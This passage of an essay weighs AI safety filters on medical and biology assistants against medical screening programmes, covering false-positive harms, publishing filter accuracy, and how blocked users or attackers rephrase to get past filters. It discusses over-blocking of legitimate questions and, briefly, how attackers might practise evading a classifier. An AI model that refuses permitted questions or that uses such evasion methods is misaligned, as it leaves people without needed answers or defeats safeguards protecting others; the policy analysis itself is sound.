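The developer should also investigate reports of harm after a block as seriously as those after an answer. Penda's staff could report any safety concern, and reviewers checked whether AI Consult had contributed to the harm or could have prevented it. One report concerned a young adult with chest pain who died after a visit in shadow mode, in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see.

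Publishing too much could help people who mean harm. Examples of harmful requests the filter missed are in effect instructions for getting past it. Exact thresholds are less useful to someone who can't see the scores, but they could still help an attacker who has a similar classifier to practise on. A low sensitivity figure might encourage attempts, so a developer could publish only a minimum figure and wait until it has fixed any serious weakness.

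This objection is weak when applied to reporting false positives. An attacker learns almost nothing from the share of pregnancy questions that a filter blocks, and anyone can already find out whether a particular question is blocked by asking it. OpenAI has published accuracy figures for both stages of its biology filter, so at least one developer considers that safe. Publishing these figures would also help a developer resist pressure to block more after a widely reported harm. The UK National Screening Committee expects the public to press for more sensitive tests, and requires programmes to be able to justify their decisions about sensitivity scientifically.

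### Where the comparison with screening fails

The argument from screening has three premises: a filter is a test applied mostly to harmless questions, both kinds of error cause harm, and the right measure is benefit minus harm. But filters differ from screening programmes in ways that weaken some conclusions people might draw from the argument.

Screening programmes invite people who feel well and would otherwise have been left alone, which is a strong reason to demand proof of benefit first. Users of a medical assistant come to it with a question, so a developer that launches a new model with a filter hasn't disturbed anyone in this way. This weakens the argument that a developer must prove a filter's net benefit before using it.

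False alarms are no less important in a blocking system than in breast screening. Someone who asks about a symptom or a diagnosis already needs an answer, so a block may harm them more than a false alarm harms a healthy person. A woman can also decline a mammogram and still see her doctor, but a user can't use the model without the filter.

**Developers can change a filter quickly.** A screening programme may take years to test and reorganise, but Anthropic reversed its hidden safeguard within two days and rebuilt its biology filter in about two months. Launching a filter that is too wide is therefore less serious than launching a harmful screening programme, provided the developer looks for the harm and corrects it. Because filters can change so quickly, old measurements such as the June audit are also weaker evidence about a current filter.

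**Misuse can harm people who never agreed to the risk.** The British committee won't consider a screening programme that has no prospect of benefiting the person screened. A filter against biological weapons would fail that rule, because it burdens people with harmless questions and mainly benefits potential victims. The risk to others weakens the conclusion that each user should be free to weigh the risks and opt out, as a woman can with a mammogram.

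Screening for infectious disease is a closer comparison for a filter against misuse. Wilson and Jungner explain that health services first introduced chest X-rays mainly to stop tuberculosis from spreading, and that helping the patient was secondary. Missing very few cases was important partly because an infected person could pass the disease on. A filter against misuse should still be judged by its net effect, including the effect on everyone whom misuse could harm. With a filter against bad advice, the person who asks usually bears both the risk of bad advice and the risk of being blocked, so the comparison with cancer screening and the case for individual choice remain strong.

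A blocked user can rephrase the question or try another company's assistant. This reduces both the harm of false alarms and the benefit of correct blocks, so it weakens conclusions based on counting blocked questions.

In the earlier example with a 1% false-positive rate, the filter blocked 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless questions. Suppose half the people behind the harmful requests get through by rephrasing, and half the rest get equally good help elsewhere. The filter then stops about 24 of them. If 30% of the people with harmless questions also get the main model's answer by rephrasing, about 7,000 still go without it. The number of lasting false alarms for each harmful request stopped would rise from 105 to about 295.

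The ratio would fall instead if patients rephrased more successfully than attackers. Attackers probably try harder, but patients have nothing to hide and may need to change only a word or two.
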